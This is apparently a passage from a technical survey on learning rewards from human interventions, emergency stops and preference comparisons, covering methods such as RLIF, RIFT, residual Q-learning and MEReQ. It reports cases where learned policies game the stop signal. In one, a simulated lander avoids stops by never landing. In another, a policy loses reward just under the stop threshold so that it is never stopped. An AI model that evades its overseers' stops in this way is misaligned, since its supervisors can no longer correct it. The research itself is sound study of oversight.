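In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) treat both intervention and non-intervention as feedback, and write each as a constraint on the value function the robot learns. Their system learned to avoid collisions in a driving task from about one minute of expert control. Korkmaz and Bıyık likewise treat silence as a sign that the robot's behaviour was good enough. They tested their method on a real robot arm that had to fit an octagonal block through a matching hole. It reached 80 percent success after four rounds of three runs each, while the other imitation methods they tested struggled to improve.

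Their simulated experiments are weaker evidence, because the simulated people intervened according to the same model that the method fits. They also chose k by hand to keep interventions below 30 percent, so its values don't measure human effort. A study with ten participants is more informative. The participants took over about 30 to 40 percent of the time, and the model predicted these takeovers better than both a neural network trained on earlier rounds and a rule that always predicts no takeover.

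Silence is evidence about U only if the person noticed the behaviour. Someone who looked away has not accepted anything, and someone who expected a different action has accepted only the action they expected. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that people predict the robot accurately and list this as a limitation. Another limitation is that people sometimes wait for a robot to fail in a recoverable way before they step in, so their silence until then is not approval.

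If the reviewer in the example never read B, the lower limit of −1.5 disappears. Developers could partly address this by planting known mistakes to estimate how many reviewers read closely. Suppose 1,000 reviewers receive B, 100 correct it, and the planted mistakes show that at least 80 percent read closely. Then at least 800 read B closely, and at most 100 of those corrected it, so between 700 and 900 reviewers read B closely and left it unchanged. This assumes that a fault in B is as easy to spot as a planted one.

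### Learning from interventions alone

Some methods learn only from the fact that a person intervened and ignore what the person did next. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue that people find it easier to detect a mistake than to correct it well. A safety driver may slam on the brakes just before a collision, but the car should learn to avoid such situations rather than to brake at the last moment. The RLIF method (reinforcement learning via intervention feedback) gives a reward of −1 to the step that leads to an intervention and 0 to every other step, so the robot learns to avoid interventions.

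In simulation, an expert intervened with a probability of about 0.95 when its action was better than the robot's by more than a threshold δ, and rarely otherwise. The expert compared the actions using a separate value function, which could be much better than the expert's own policy. The table compares RLIF with HG-DAgger, which imitates what the expert does after taking over. A score of 100 matches a reference optimal expert.

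| Task | Expert's own score | RLIF | RLIF, random interventions | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |
| Turning a pen in a robotic hand | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |

RLIF far outperformed experts who were bad at the task but good at spotting mistakes. Intervening at random times removed most of the benefit for walking and less for hopping, where the scores also varied widely. With a human operator, a real robot arm learned in 20 minutes to insert a peg with a 1.5 mm tolerance and succeeded every time. It also learned to unfold a cloth with 95 percent success.

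Luo and colleagues prove that the learned policy loses at most as much reward as the better of two policies, the expert's own and the one behind the expert's judgements, plus δε/(1 − γ). Here ε measures how often the learned policy departs from those two policies, and γ is the discount factor, the weight on the next period's reward. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.5, the added term is 5 when δ is 0.1 and 50 when δ is 1, out of a maximum total reward of 100. So the guarantee is useful only if δ is small, meaning that the expert intervenes even over small mistakes.

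### The geometry of avoiding stops

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, explain what happens when people intervene less readily. They study emergency stops, where the person supplies no replacement action. They describe a policy by its *visitation frequencies*, the share of time it spends taking each action in each state, with later steps counting for less:

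d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(state s and action a at step t).

Any mixture of two achievable sets of frequencies d(s, a) is also achievable, and the achievable sets form a *polytope*, a solid with flat sides. If φ(s, a) is the probability of a stop, the overall stop rate is Σ d(s, a) φ(s, a). This is linear in d, so the frequencies of the policies with the lowest stop rate form a *face* of the polytope, which may be a single corner, an edge or a whole side.

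For the prompt with three answers, the polytope is a triangle with a corner for each answer. If people always stop A and never stop B or C, every mixture of B and C avoids stops equally well, so the face is the edge from B to C. If they also stop B, only the corner C remains. A supervisor who stops only one dangerous action leaves a large face of policies, while one who stops every departure from the optimal action leaves a single policy.

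Pronovost and colleagues measure the *informativeness* of stops by the largest gap in true reward between two policies on the face. Stops are informative when this gap is small, because every policy that avoids them is nearly as good as the best such policy. If C is worth 3 more than B, the gap on the edge is 3. Developers can't calculate the gap from stops alone, because it depends on U.

Silence is also less informative when a person can only stop an answer than when they can edit it. Someone who could have edited B to C and didn't has shown that C is not much better than B. According to Jeon and colleagues, someone who could only have stopped B has shown that B is not much worse than no answer. They may still think C is far better.

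### Using the base policy to choose

Something else has to select a policy from the face. Pronovost and colleagues' method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), uses the base policy π0 and maximises

E Σ γᵗ [ −φ(s, a) − β · KL(π(s), π0(s)) ].

This is the usual fine-tuning objective with stops as a negative reward. RIFT optimises it with residual Q-learning. If any policies avoid stops entirely, then as β approaches zero the solution approaches the one among them that maximises log π0 plus an entropy bonus. RLIF corresponds to replacing π0 with a uniform policy, which leaves only the entropy bonus.

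In the three-answer example with A ruled out, RIFT keeps the base model's 3 to 1 odds and gives B a probability of 0.75 and C 0.25, while RLIF gives each 0.5. If B is worth 3 more than C, RIFT loses 0.75 on average compared with always choosing B. If C is worth 3 more than B, RIFT loses 2.25 on average compared with always choosing C. RLIF loses 1.5 on average in either case. Pronovost and colleagues prove more generally that whenever the face contains more than one set of frequencies, any rule for selecting one will be wrong for some reward function.

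In this limit, RIFT has the advantage of not needing the base temperature, though the paper doesn't discuss this. Stops determine which behaviours are acceptable, and π0 only selects among the acceptable behaviours. This requires assuming that avoiding a stop always matters more than anything the base model prefers.

### How the two methods performed

Pronovost and colleagues tested RIFT and RLIF in simulation, treating RLIF as the case with no weight on the base policy. The simulated supervisor knew the optimal policy and stopped the robot whenever its action was worse than the best one by more than a threshold. On a lunar lander task, they used thresholds of 1, 3 and 5. RLIF did well when the threshold was low and got worse as it rose, while RIFT improved on the base policy throughout. The difference between the methods was largest with high thresholds and good base policies.

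A loose threshold can allow a large total loss because small losses add up. A policy that loses just under the threshold at every step never triggers a stop, and with γ = 0.99 its total loss can approach 100 times the threshold.

They also tried a supervisor who stopped the lander only when it descended too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to avoid stops by staying away from the ground, so it never landed, while RIFT learned to land. Under a stricter rule that would also have stopped the expert, RIFT approached more slowly than either the expert or the base policy, and sometimes circled back for a second attempt.

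Further tests made the stops late, unreliable or mistaken:

| Change to the stops | RLIF success | RIFT success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62–66% | 99% |
| Delay of 32 steps | 1% | 99% |
| 99% chance of missing a warranted stop at each step | 20% | 95% |
| False stop in about 95% of successful runs | 38% | 85% |
| False stop in about 99% of successful runs | 59% | 61% |

RIFT's tolerance of missed stops is encouraging for supervisors whose attention wanders, but the misses were random, so a persistent mistake still led to a stop eventually. A supervisor who never recognises some kind of mistake will never stop it, and the face will then include policies that make that mistake.

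Ending a run can also teach a robot to avoid stops, even without a penalty, because the robot loses any later reward. When Pronovost and colleagues treated a stop as the end of the task and set the penalty to zero, the lander still learned to avoid stops and its success rate collapsed. So they made the training algorithm count the estimated value of the state after the stop, as if the task had continued.

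RIFT's results depend heavily on where the base policy comes from. In the main experiments, the base policies had learned by imitating demonstrations from the optimal policy, so their probabilities contained information about the task that the stops lacked. To test this explanation, Pronovost and colleagues trained a base policy only on the stop signal, with a bonus for variety. It succeeded nearly 50 percent of the time, yet RIFT barely changed its success rate. For a base policy to help, its probabilities must therefore favour the right behaviour among the options that nobody stops, and its success rate is a poor guide to whether they do. It is uncertain whether the probabilities of a model trained to imitate all kinds of text would favour the right behaviour in this way.

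These experiments involved no human subjects because, as Pronovost and colleagues explain, it is hard to control precisely how people intervene. Their main simulated supervisor compares each action with the best possible one, so it has to know what the best one is. This makes its silence more informative than the silence of a person who only compares continuing with stopping. In the experiments by Luo and colleagues and by Korkmaz and Bıyık, people could take over the controls, so those results don't show how people use a stop button when it is their only way to intervene.

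## Rewards that no amount of data can tell apart

A delivery robot that goes to the office and mostly stays there might be rewarded for being in the office, or it might be rewarded for arriving and penalised for leaving. The two explanations can predict exactly the same behaviour in every room, so watching the robot for longer wouldn't show which is correct. This ambiguity arises whenever actions have later consequences. It affects both the implied base objective r0 and the rewards that developers learn from corrections.

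### Counting the free rewards

Suppose an observer knows the exact probability of each of A actions in each of X states, how actions lead from state to state, the discount factor γ and the temperature of the softmax choices. The reward function has AX unknown numbers, one for each action in each state. The probabilities in each state sum to 1, so they provide only (A − 1)X independent numbers. That leaves X rewards free, one per state. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021, *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*) credit this count to the economist John Rust and to Magnac and Thesmar (2002, *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*).

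The softmax formula shows where the freedom comes from. Take the temperature to be 1. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and choosing by softmax afterwards, and let V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a) be the value of being in state s. If s′ is the next state, then

log p(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), and Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)].

Solving for the reward gives

**r(s, a) = log p(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)].**

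The observer knows the choice probabilities but not V. We can assign any number to each state, and the formula will give a reward function that has those numbers as its state values and produces the observed choice probabilities.

Two reward functions that come from different choices of V therefore differ only by a term of the form

r′(s, a) − r(s, a) = γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s).

Adding such a term is called *potential shaping*, and Φ(s) is the *potential* of state s. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) explains that potential shaping is the only change to r(s, a) that leaves softmax behaviour the same when γ, the temperature and the effects of actions are known.

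### A robot with two rooms

Suppose the robot moves between a kitchen and an office, with a discount factor of γ = 0.5. The first reward function gives a reward of 1 for each step the robot stays in the office. The second adds potential shaping to the first, with a potential of 0 for the kitchen and 2 for the office. The third is the reward function of a robot that ignores future rewards (γ = 0).

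| Action | Paid for being there | Paid for arriving | No foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the kitchen | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the office | 0 | 1 | 0.35 |
| Stay in the office | 1 | 0 | 1.35 |
| Go back to the kitchen | 0 | −2 | 0 |

Under all three rewards, a robot in the kitchen goes to the office 59 percent of the time, and a robot in the office stays there 79 percent of the time. The second column adds 1 to every step that ends in the office and subtracts 2 from every step that starts there, so staying in the office earns 1 less than in the first column. Each added 1 is canceled by the 2 subtracted on the next step, because the discount of 0.5 halves that 2.

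The third column illustrates a result that Magnac and Thesmar attribute to Manski: any behaviour that a forward-looking chooser could produce could also come from one who ignores the future. So behaviour doesn't determine γ, just as it doesn't determine the temperature.

In a one-off choice with a known temperature, behaviour determines the difference in reward between two options, but this is no longer true when the future matters. For example, staying in the office earns 1 more than leaving in the first column and 2 more in the second. Magnac and Thesmar show that if γ and the noise distribution are known, behaviour still determines some differences between *sequences* of actions. One sequence takes some action now and a reference action next, and the other takes the reference action both times. Here, the reference action is whichever one puts the robot in the kitchen. Staying in the office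 for one step, then leaving, is worth 1 more than leaving immediately and staying in the kitchen under each of the first two reward functions. The potentials cancel because both sequences start in the office and end in the kitchen.

### When a data source is good enough

Whether an ambiguity is harmful depends on what the reward will be used for. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) give a test for this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They treat a source of data as a function that takes a reward function and returns the data that reward function would produce. The data are sufficient for a task if any two reward functions that would produce the same data also lead to the same result in the task.

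In the running example with answers A, B and C, comparisons put the rewards (0, 0, 3) and (10, 10, 13) in the same class. Both make C the best answer, so comparisons are enough to pick it, but not to decide whether C is worth more than 5.

The table gives the results for five sources, each with unlimited data. The softmax rows assume a known temperature.

| Data | What stays open |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
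| Softmax actions in every state | Potential shaping, and how an action's average reward divides among its possible outcomes |
| Softmax comparisons of whole trajectories from a starting state | Potential shaping with equal potentials at all starting states, and the rewards of unreachable steps |
| Softmax comparisons of parts of trajectories | The rewards of impossible steps |
| Error-free comparisons of whole trajectories from a starting state | At least everything in the third row, and the scale of the rewards |

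Optimal behaviour gives the least information about how bad a mistake is. An optimal robot that always goes to the office and stays there would behave the same way whether the penalty for leaving were 0.01 or a million. A robot that chooses its actions by softmax leaves 21 percent of the time, which rules out a penalty of a million.

Comparisons of parts of trajectories reveal the most. Someone comparing the single step of going to the office with that of staying in the kitchen would choose each equally often under the first reward function, but would choose going 73 percent of the time under the second. This works only if people judge a step by the reward within it. Under some models of preference, people also consider where the step leads, which changes the classes of reward functions that the data cannot tell apart.

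Noisy comparisons can reveal more than perfect ones. A perfect judge would always choose C over A, whether the gap in reward was 0.1 or 100, while a softmax judge who chooses C 95 percent of the time reveals a gap of about 3. Skalse and colleagues caution that this depends on the exact form of the noise, and that many other kinds would not reveal the gap.

Knowing only the order of the rewards may not be enough even to choose the best action. Suppose C is better than B and B is better than A, and a system must choose between giving B for certain and a gamble that gives A or C with equal probability. The gamble is better if the rewards for A, B and C are 0, 1 and 3, but B is better if they are 0, 2.5 and 3.

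Skalse and colleagues find that most of the data sources they study, apart from error-free comparisons, are sufficient for computing an optimal policy in the environment where the data came from. This is reassuring for developers who only want a good policy, but less reassuring for anyone who wants to know what people value. Skalse and Abate (2024) distinguish between these two goals in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Combining sources doesn't help much, because in a single environment most of them leave similar ambiguities about the reward.

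The reassurance also depends on people discounting the future by the same factor at every step. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, consider people who weight a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + t), which fits human behaviour better. In their example, buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefits a step after that are worth 30. Before buying, the plan to join and exercise is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1. After buying, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so the person goes home. Skalse and Abate prove that watching such people is generally not enough to work out the optimal policy, even if the observer knows the discount function. People who take over from a robot or stop it also weigh later consequences, so the same problem could affect corrections.

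### One constant per prompt

When a language model gives a single answer and we treat the whole answer as one choice, there are no later states. The ambiguity then reduces to the familiar constant per prompt, which affects neither the predicted comparisons nor the fine-tuned model. In the 2023 paper that introduced direct preference optimization, Rafailov and colleagues show that each class of rewards that differ only by such constants contains one of the form β log[π(y|x)/π0(y|x)], where π is some model. This is the member of the class for which

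Σ π0(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) = 1.

For the running example with β = 1, it is (−1.07, −1.07, 1.93) rather than (0, 0, 3).

The constant this formula picks depends on the base model as well as people's preferences. Suppose the base model had already given C 90 percent of the time, and A and B 5 percent each. With the same comparisons, the log-ratio for C would be 0.10 instead of 1.93, because fine-tuning could not have made C much more likely than it already was.

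This doesn't matter for choosing an answer or for comparing two models on a fixed set of prompts, since the constants add the same amount to both models' averages. If the comparisons are equally noisy for all prompts, developers can also work out which prompts would benefit most from a better answer, because replacing A with C gains 3 whatever the constant is.

The constants do matter if developers compare scores across prompts directly. Suppose they build a training set by keeping every answer with a log-ratio above 1. They would keep C with the first base model and discard it with the second, although people prefer C equally strongly in both cases. The filter would tend to remove good answers to prompts that the base model already handled well.

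Rafailov and colleagues point out that adding an unsuitable constant to the reward leaves the optimal model unchanged but can make the updates in ordinary reinforcement learning very noisy, which makes training harder. Earlier systems dealt with this by subtracting the score of a human-written answer from the reward.

### Adding rewards over several steps

In a conversation, each answer affects what the user asks next, so the constants can change which answer a model learns to give. (This application is our own.) Suppose A and C lead to different follow-up questions. Developers learn separate rewards for the replies to each question, then train the model on the sum over both turns. If the best reply happens to have a learned reward of 5 after A and 0 after C, the totals are 0 + 5 = 5 for starting with A and 3 + 0 = 3 for starting with C. The model learns to start with A, although no comparison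 supports the difference between 5 and 0.

This differs from potential shaping, which would have subtracted the extra 5 from the first turn. Developers can avoid the problem by asking people to compare whole conversations that start with the same message. Then only the ambiguity in the third row of the table remains, and it can't change the ranking of conversations that start the same way and that the model can produce.

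Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, apply potential shaping to the tokens within an answer. They set γ = 1 and give finished answers a potential of zero. The result is like the earlier formula for the implied reward of a token, but with the log-ratio in place of the log-probability:

β log[π1(token)/π0(token)] = reward of the token + V(text after it) − V(text before it).

The log-ratios of a fine-tuned model are therefore one possible set of token rewards. Many others fit the comparisons equally well, because the potentials again cancel over a complete answer.

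These token scores can still be informative. Rafailov and colleagues edited a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job offer of 38k to include a salary of 250k and a management position. Their fine-tuned model gave low scores to the wrong words and similar scores to the rest, although it was trained only on comparisons of whole summaries. They present this as an early, qualitative sign that such training can locate errors. But a token's score includes the change in V, so it measures how much the token changed the prospects of the whole answer. A harmless word that usually comes before a mistake would also score badly. For the same reason, the total for an unfinished answer includes the potential at the point where it stops, so developers can't treat it as the reward earned so far.

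### Using a reward somewhere else

A reward learned in one environment may give the wrong behaviour in another. Suppose the robot reaches the office half the time it tries, and its behaviour shows that the average reward for trying is 1. The reward could be 1 for both outcomes, or 101 for success and −99 for failure. If someone repairs the floor so that the robot always succeeds, trying is worth 1 under the first reward and 101 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever an action's outcomes have different probabilities in the new environment, its average reward there could be any number. The result applies to every source of data that depends only on the values of actions, including softmax behaviour.

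It also relies on rewards that may vary with the outcome. Developers could rule this out by assuming that the reward depends only on the state and the action, but reward functions that differ by potential shaping could still predict different behaviour when the environment changes. In the example of the robot in two rooms, the two reward functions predict identical behaviour while the office door works. Suppose the door then jams, so that trying to leave the kitchen has no effect. Under the first reward function, trying and staying both earn 0, so the robot tries half the time. Under the second, each attempt earns 1 even though the robot never arrives, so it tries 73 percent of the time.

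This problem doesn't arise when a language model writes a single answer, because adding a token always has the same effect on the text. But in conversations and tool use, what happens next depends on a user or another program, so a reward learned from one group of users could be unreliable with another, even if both want the same things. Some predictions about new situations still hold, and Kalouptsidi and colleagues work out conditions under which all the reward functions in a class give the same prediction.

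### Answers that nobody compared

Human comparisons of whole trajectories also leave the rewards of unreachable steps undetermined. This can matter for a language model, which gives some probability to almost any text and so can produce answers that nobody has compared. It seems harmless for a robot, which doesn't need a reward for a step it can't take.

Comparisons connect answers in chains. If people compare A with C and C with B, the gap between A and B follows. If a fourth answer, D, never appears in a comparison, its reward could be anything. If people compare D only with a fifth answer, E, the gap between D and E is known, but both could be far better or far worse than A, B and C. Each group of connected answers therefore has its own free constant, instead of one constant for the whole prompt. These constants affect which answer is best, so they matter even when developers only want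 to choose an answer.

A reward model will give D a score anyway, even though the comparisons fit a score of 0 and a score of 8 equally well. Skalse and colleagues make a similar point about moving to an environment with very different reachable states, where the learned reward depends mostly on the learning algorithm's built-in tendencies. Suppose the base model gives D with probability 0.01, taken from A's share, and β = 1. The fine-tuned model then gives D 0.3 percent of the time if the learned reward for D is 0, and 91 percent of the time if it is 8.

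If developers kept sampling pairs of answers from the base model, D would eventually appear, so its reward is uncertain only because of sampling error. But this makes no practical difference if D has a probability of one in a billion. Also, many developers train on a fixed set of comparisons, which may have come from another model.

Rafailov and colleagues found signs that fine-tuning moves probability towards such answers. They first trained a model to imitate the preferred summaries in a dataset of Reddit posts, then fine-tuned it on the comparisons. The gap between the log-ratios of preferred and rejected summaries grew as intended, but both log-ratios fell. Some fall is unavoidable, because the average log-ratio over the base model's own answers is always negative once the model has changed. In the running example, the average is −0.77 and the lost probability goes to C, which people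 did compare. But in the summarization experiment, both the preferred and rejected summaries became less likely, so the probability went to other texts.

Another experiment by Rafailov and colleagues suggests that the learned reward is less reliable further from the data. They used beam search, which keeps several partial summaries at each step and looks for one with a high total probability. With five candidates, the summaries beat the human-preferred ones 10 to 15 percent more often than with one. With more than five, the summaries became extremely long and won less often. Length bias can't explain the drop, because GPT-4, which judged the summaries, tends to favour long answers. The wider search may have found kinds of text that nobody had rated, though Rafailov and colleagues describe the result only as a sign of over-optimizing the reward.

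A stronger KL penalty reduces the risk from D, but it also limits the probability of C, which people prefer to A and B 95 percent of the time. With a learned reward of 8 for D, raising β from 1 to 4 lowers D's probability from 91 to 6 percent. C then gets only 18 percent, compared with 69 percent at β = 1 in the example without D. Asking people to compare D with C would address the problem directly.

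## Learning only the difference from the base model

Potential shaping doesn't change which policy is best, so developers who only want a better policy might not need to know r0. *Residual Q-Learning* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2023) shows that they don't, under certain conditions. It takes a robot or simulated car that already has a policy, which it may have learned by imitating people, and trains it to meet an extra requirement, such as keeping to the right-hand lane, without losing what it already does well. Nobody has to know the original reward function. The method uses the base model's probabilities, its temperature α and the residual reward rR. Anyone who can run the base model can get its probabilities, but the temperature is much harder to find.

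### Subtracting the base model's equation

As before, let Q0(s, a) and V0(s) be the base model's values for an action and a state, now with temperature α. They satisfy the *soft Bellman equation*:

Q0(s, a) = r0(s, a) + γ E[V0(s′)], where V0(s) = α log Σ exp(Q0(s, a)/α).

Softmax choice also implies that

Q0(s, a) = α log π0(a|s) + V0(s).

In the corrected task, the reward is r0 + rR. The new policy has its own temperature α1, which developers choose, and its values satisfy

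Q1(s, a) = r0(s, a) + rR(s, a) + γ E[V1(s′)], where V1(s) = α1 log Σ exp(Q1(s, a)/α1).

Define the residual value as QR = Q1 − Q0. Subtracting the base model's equation from the new one gives

QR(s, a) = rR(s, a) + γ E[V1(s′) − V0(s′)].

The reward r0 has dropped out, but V1 and V0 still depend on it. To remove them, write Q1 as QR + α log π0 + V0 and substitute this into the formula for V1. V0(s) is the same for every action, so it comes out of the logarithm:

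V1(s) = V0(s) + α1 log Σ exp([QR(s, a) + α log π0(a|s)]/α1).

The difference V1 − V0 is therefore just the last term, and

**QR(s, a) = rR(s, a) + γ E[α1 log Σ exp([QR(s′, a′) + α log π0(a′|s′)]/α1)].**

An algorithm can start with QR = 0 everywhere and apply the right-hand side repeatedly until the values settle. The new policy is then

π1(a|s) ∝ exp([QR(s, a) + α log π0(a|s)]/α1).

This works because the rewards r0 and α log π0 differ only by potential shaping, with V0 as the potential, so adding rR to either gives the same best policy. The discount factor and the effects of actions must be the same in both tasks, or the V0 terms won't cancel. Econometricians have a similar result for changes that add a known amount to people's payoffs.

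In the two-room example, with temperature 1 and γ = 0.5, the robot goes from the kitchen to the office 59 percent of the time and stays in the office 79 percent of the time. Suppose a correction subtracts 1 for each step it stays in the office. If the original reward was 1 for each of those steps, the total reward is now always zero, and the robot should move at random. Residual Q-learning gives this result without using the original reward. In the kitchen, QR is −0.19 for staying and −0.54 for going, which exactly cancels the robot's preference for going. The result is the same if the original reward was for arriving at the office, with a penalty for leaving.

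Applying the correction one step at a time, by multiplying each probability by exp(rR) and rescaling, would fail here. It changes nothing in the kitchen, where rR is zero, so the robot would still head for the office 59 percent of the time. For a single answer to a prompt, there is no next state, so QR equals rR and the new policy is proportional to π0^(α/α1) · exp(rR/α1). This is the usual fine-tuning formula if α and α1 both equal β.

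### Parking without touching the lines

Li and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks. The hardest was parking a car, with a correction that penalised touching the boundaries of the parking slots.

| Policy | Parked successfully | Never touched a boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy from reinforcement learning | 99% | 58% |
| The same policy after correction | 99% | 96% |
| Base policy from imitation | 71% | 11% |
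| The same policy after correction | 84% | 66% |
| New policy trained on both rewards | 99% | 74% |

The correction even improved the imitating policy's parking, perhaps because avoiding the boundaries kept the car inside the slot. The corrected policy in the second row touched boundaries less often than the policy trained on both rewards, but scored slightly worse on the original parking reward. Li and colleagues attribute such differences to approximation errors. Giving log π0 too little weight would produce the same pattern, because the correction would then have more influence than intended.

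They also tried adding the KL penalty to the reward and using a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but it failed to learn to park. They suggest that staying close to the base policy's probabilities doesn't guarantee good parking. But the same algorithm also failed with the reward rR + ω′ log π0, where ω′ is a weight, and they prove that this is equivalent to their own method. The failures are therefore stronger evidence that these rewards are hard to optimise than that they are the wrong rewards. Pronovost and colleagues prove that residual Q-learning and KL-penalised fine-tuning have the same solution when the weights on entropy and on the KL penalty are equal.

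The equivalence is also useful in practice. *Residual-MPPI* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses rR + ω′ log π0 to score possible action sequences while the system is running, with no further training of the policy. The method made GT Sophy 1.0, a champion-level agent for a car-racing game, obey extra constraints without using its original reward.

All these methods rely on π0 being informative in the situations the corrected policy reaches. Li and colleagues list this as a limitation, since a policy that learned by imitation may have seen few examples of those situations. Its probabilities there may reflect little about what people want.

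### Inferring the difference from takeovers

Residual Q-learning needs someone to supply rR. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *MEReQ*, infer it from human takeovers. They write the person's objective as

U(s, a) = r0(s, a) + θ · f(s, a),

where f is a list of features on which the person and the base policy may disagree, and θ contains the unknown weights. For a car, f might be a single number for how far right its lane is.

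Chen and colleagues build on *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from behaviour. Their version assumes softmax choice between whole courses of action, based on total reward. To make the observed takeovers more probable, the algorithm changes θ in the direction

(feature totals while the person was in control) − (feature totals expected under the current estimate of U).

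If the person keeps right more than the current policy does, the weight on keeping right goes up. The expected totals depend on r0, but the algorithm can estimate them by running the current policy in simulation. Residual Q-learning can produce that policy from π0, α and θ. MEReQ alternates between updating θ and updating the policy, then collects more takeovers. It also counts the early part of each stretch without a takeover as if the person had chosen it.

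In the simulated experiments, the expert was a policy whose reward was the base policy's plus one extra term. In highway driving, the extra term rewarded keeping right. In the other task, a robot arm pushed a wine bottle to a goal, and the extra term encouraged pushing near the bottom so that the bottle wouldn't tip over. Each method ran with 8 random seeds and 10 rounds of data collection per seed. Chen and colleagues counted how many steps of expert control a method needed before the share of time under expert control fell to 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. They also measured the total reward of the bottle-pushing policies that had reached 0.10:

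| Bottle-pushing policy | Average return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | −115.9 | 25.9 |
| MEReQ | −140.5 | 30.8 |
| HG-DAgger, from a copy of the base policy | −157.5 | 46.1 |
| MEReQ without evidence from silence | −184.7 | 46.9 |
| Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, from the same base policy | −214.1 | 36.7 |

MEReQ closed about three quarters of the gap between ordinary inverse reinforcement learning and the expert. Much of this improvement came from assuming that the expert approved of the policy's behavior whenever they did not intervene. Without that assumption, MEReQ did worse than HG-DAgger, which simply imitates the expert.

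MEReQ reduced expert time more clearly in driving than in bottle pushing. To reach the 0.05 threshold in driving, it needed about 2,250 steps of expert control, compared with 4,330 for ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. In bottle pushing, it needed about 2,340, compared with 2,980, and the confidence intervals overlapped. Chen and colleagues then ran three trials per method with the same threshold and a human in place of the simulated expert. MEReQ needed 654 steps of human control in driving, compared with 1,270, and 423 with a real robot arm, compared with 564.

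These results depend on three assumptions that takeovers alone don't establish:

- The base policy is optimal for some reward under softmax choice.
- Its temperature is known. The settings for bottle pushing list a fixed value of 0.035. Chen and colleagues trained the base policy themselves, so they were in a good position to pick a reasonable value, but people who download someone else's model are not.
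- The feature list contains everything on which the person and the base policy disagree.

The feature list probably accounts for some of MEReQ's advantage, since ordinary inverse reinforcement learning has to learn weights for the other features too. The experiments don't test what happens when the list is wrong. The simulated experts differed from the base policy on exactly one feature, and the human operators had instructions to care about the same thing.

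### When the prior reward is known

In some projects, developers do know the reward they start from, because they wrote it. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) start with a prior reward, such as the distance between a robot's hand and the object it should move, and learn a second term so that the sum fits comparisons between pieces of behaviour. The prior reward can also come from demonstrations or from code written by a language model.

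The comparisons are about whole behaviours, so with enough of them the sum of the prior reward and the learned residual has to match U, whatever the prior reward is. Subtracting the prior reward then gives the residual. A bad prior reward slows learning, but more comparisons can correct it. Cao and colleagues tested an extreme case by reversing the sign of the prior reward on a simulated button-pressing task. A robot trained only on the reversed reward learned nothing useful, but it succeeded 100 percent of the time when the learned residual was added.

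A good prior reward helps most when the comparisons are few or unreliable. With 10 percent of the comparisons wrong, a standard method succeeded 16 percent of the time, and adding a handwritten prior reward raised this to 99 percent. With 15 percent wrong, the prior reward raised success from 2 to 46 percent. It also sped up learning in a test with five volunteers, who made 400 comparisons in total. This test is fairly weak evidence about human judgement, because the volunteers could see a reward score above each clip.

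None of this applies to corrections that record only what the base model gets wrong. If r0 is unknown and people never judge the whole answer, the data can't correct a mistake about r0, and U will contain the same mistake.

### Which half the data reveal

The effect of not knowing α depends on what people's corrections record. The following derivation is our own and covers a single answer to a prompt.

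Suppose first that people choose between answers on their full merits, by softmax with their own temperature τ. If πH(y) is the probability that they choose answer y, then

**U(y) = τ log πH(y) + constant.**

The base model doesn't appear in this formula. Unlimited data determine U up to a constant and people's own temperature, which Bradley–Terry sets to 1. The residual is then

rR(y) = τ log πH(y) − α log π0(y) + constant,

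so it varies with α.

Now suppose that people's corrections record only the change they want from the base model. The data determine rR up to a constant, and

**U(y) = rR(y) + α log π0(y) + constant.**

Here U varies with α. The table shows both cases for the learned reward of (0, 0, 3), with values for A, B and C relative to A:

| α | Residual, if (0, 0, 3) is U | U, if (0, 0, 3) is the residual |
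|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0, 0.35, 3.90) | (0, −0.35, 2.10) |
| 1 | (0, 0.69, 4.79) | (0, −0.69, 1.21) |
| 1.5 | (0, 1.04, 5.69) | (0, −1.04, 0.31) |
| 3 | (0, 2.08, 8.38) | (0, −2.08, −2.38) |

If people judged the answers on their full merits, C is best by 3 in every row. Developers can use the wrong α without harm, as long as they use the same one to estimate the residual and to add the log π0 term back. Suppose they assume α = 1 and get a residual of (0, 0.69, 4.79). Adding 1 × log π0 gives (0, 0, 3). But if someone else adds 3 × log π0 to this residual, the total is (0, −1.39, −0.58), and A comes out best. A published residual reward is therefore of little use without the α used to estimate it.

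MEReQ belongs to this case because someone who takes over from the robot acts on everything they want, not just on where they disagree with it. MEReQ also uses the same α to estimate the residual and to train the policy. An error in α should therefore do limited damage if the listed features are flexible enough to make up for it.

If people recorded only the change they wanted, C's advantage over A is

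U(C) − U(A) = 3 − α log 6.

As before, this is positive only if α is below about 1.67. If developers can justify a range of 0.5 to 1.5 for α, C's advantage lies in [0.31, 2.10], so C is better, though by an uncertain amount. If they can justify only the wider range of 0.5 to 3, the interval is [−2.38, 2.10], and either answer could be better. Both intervals are sharp because every α in the range predicts the same base behaviour and corrections.

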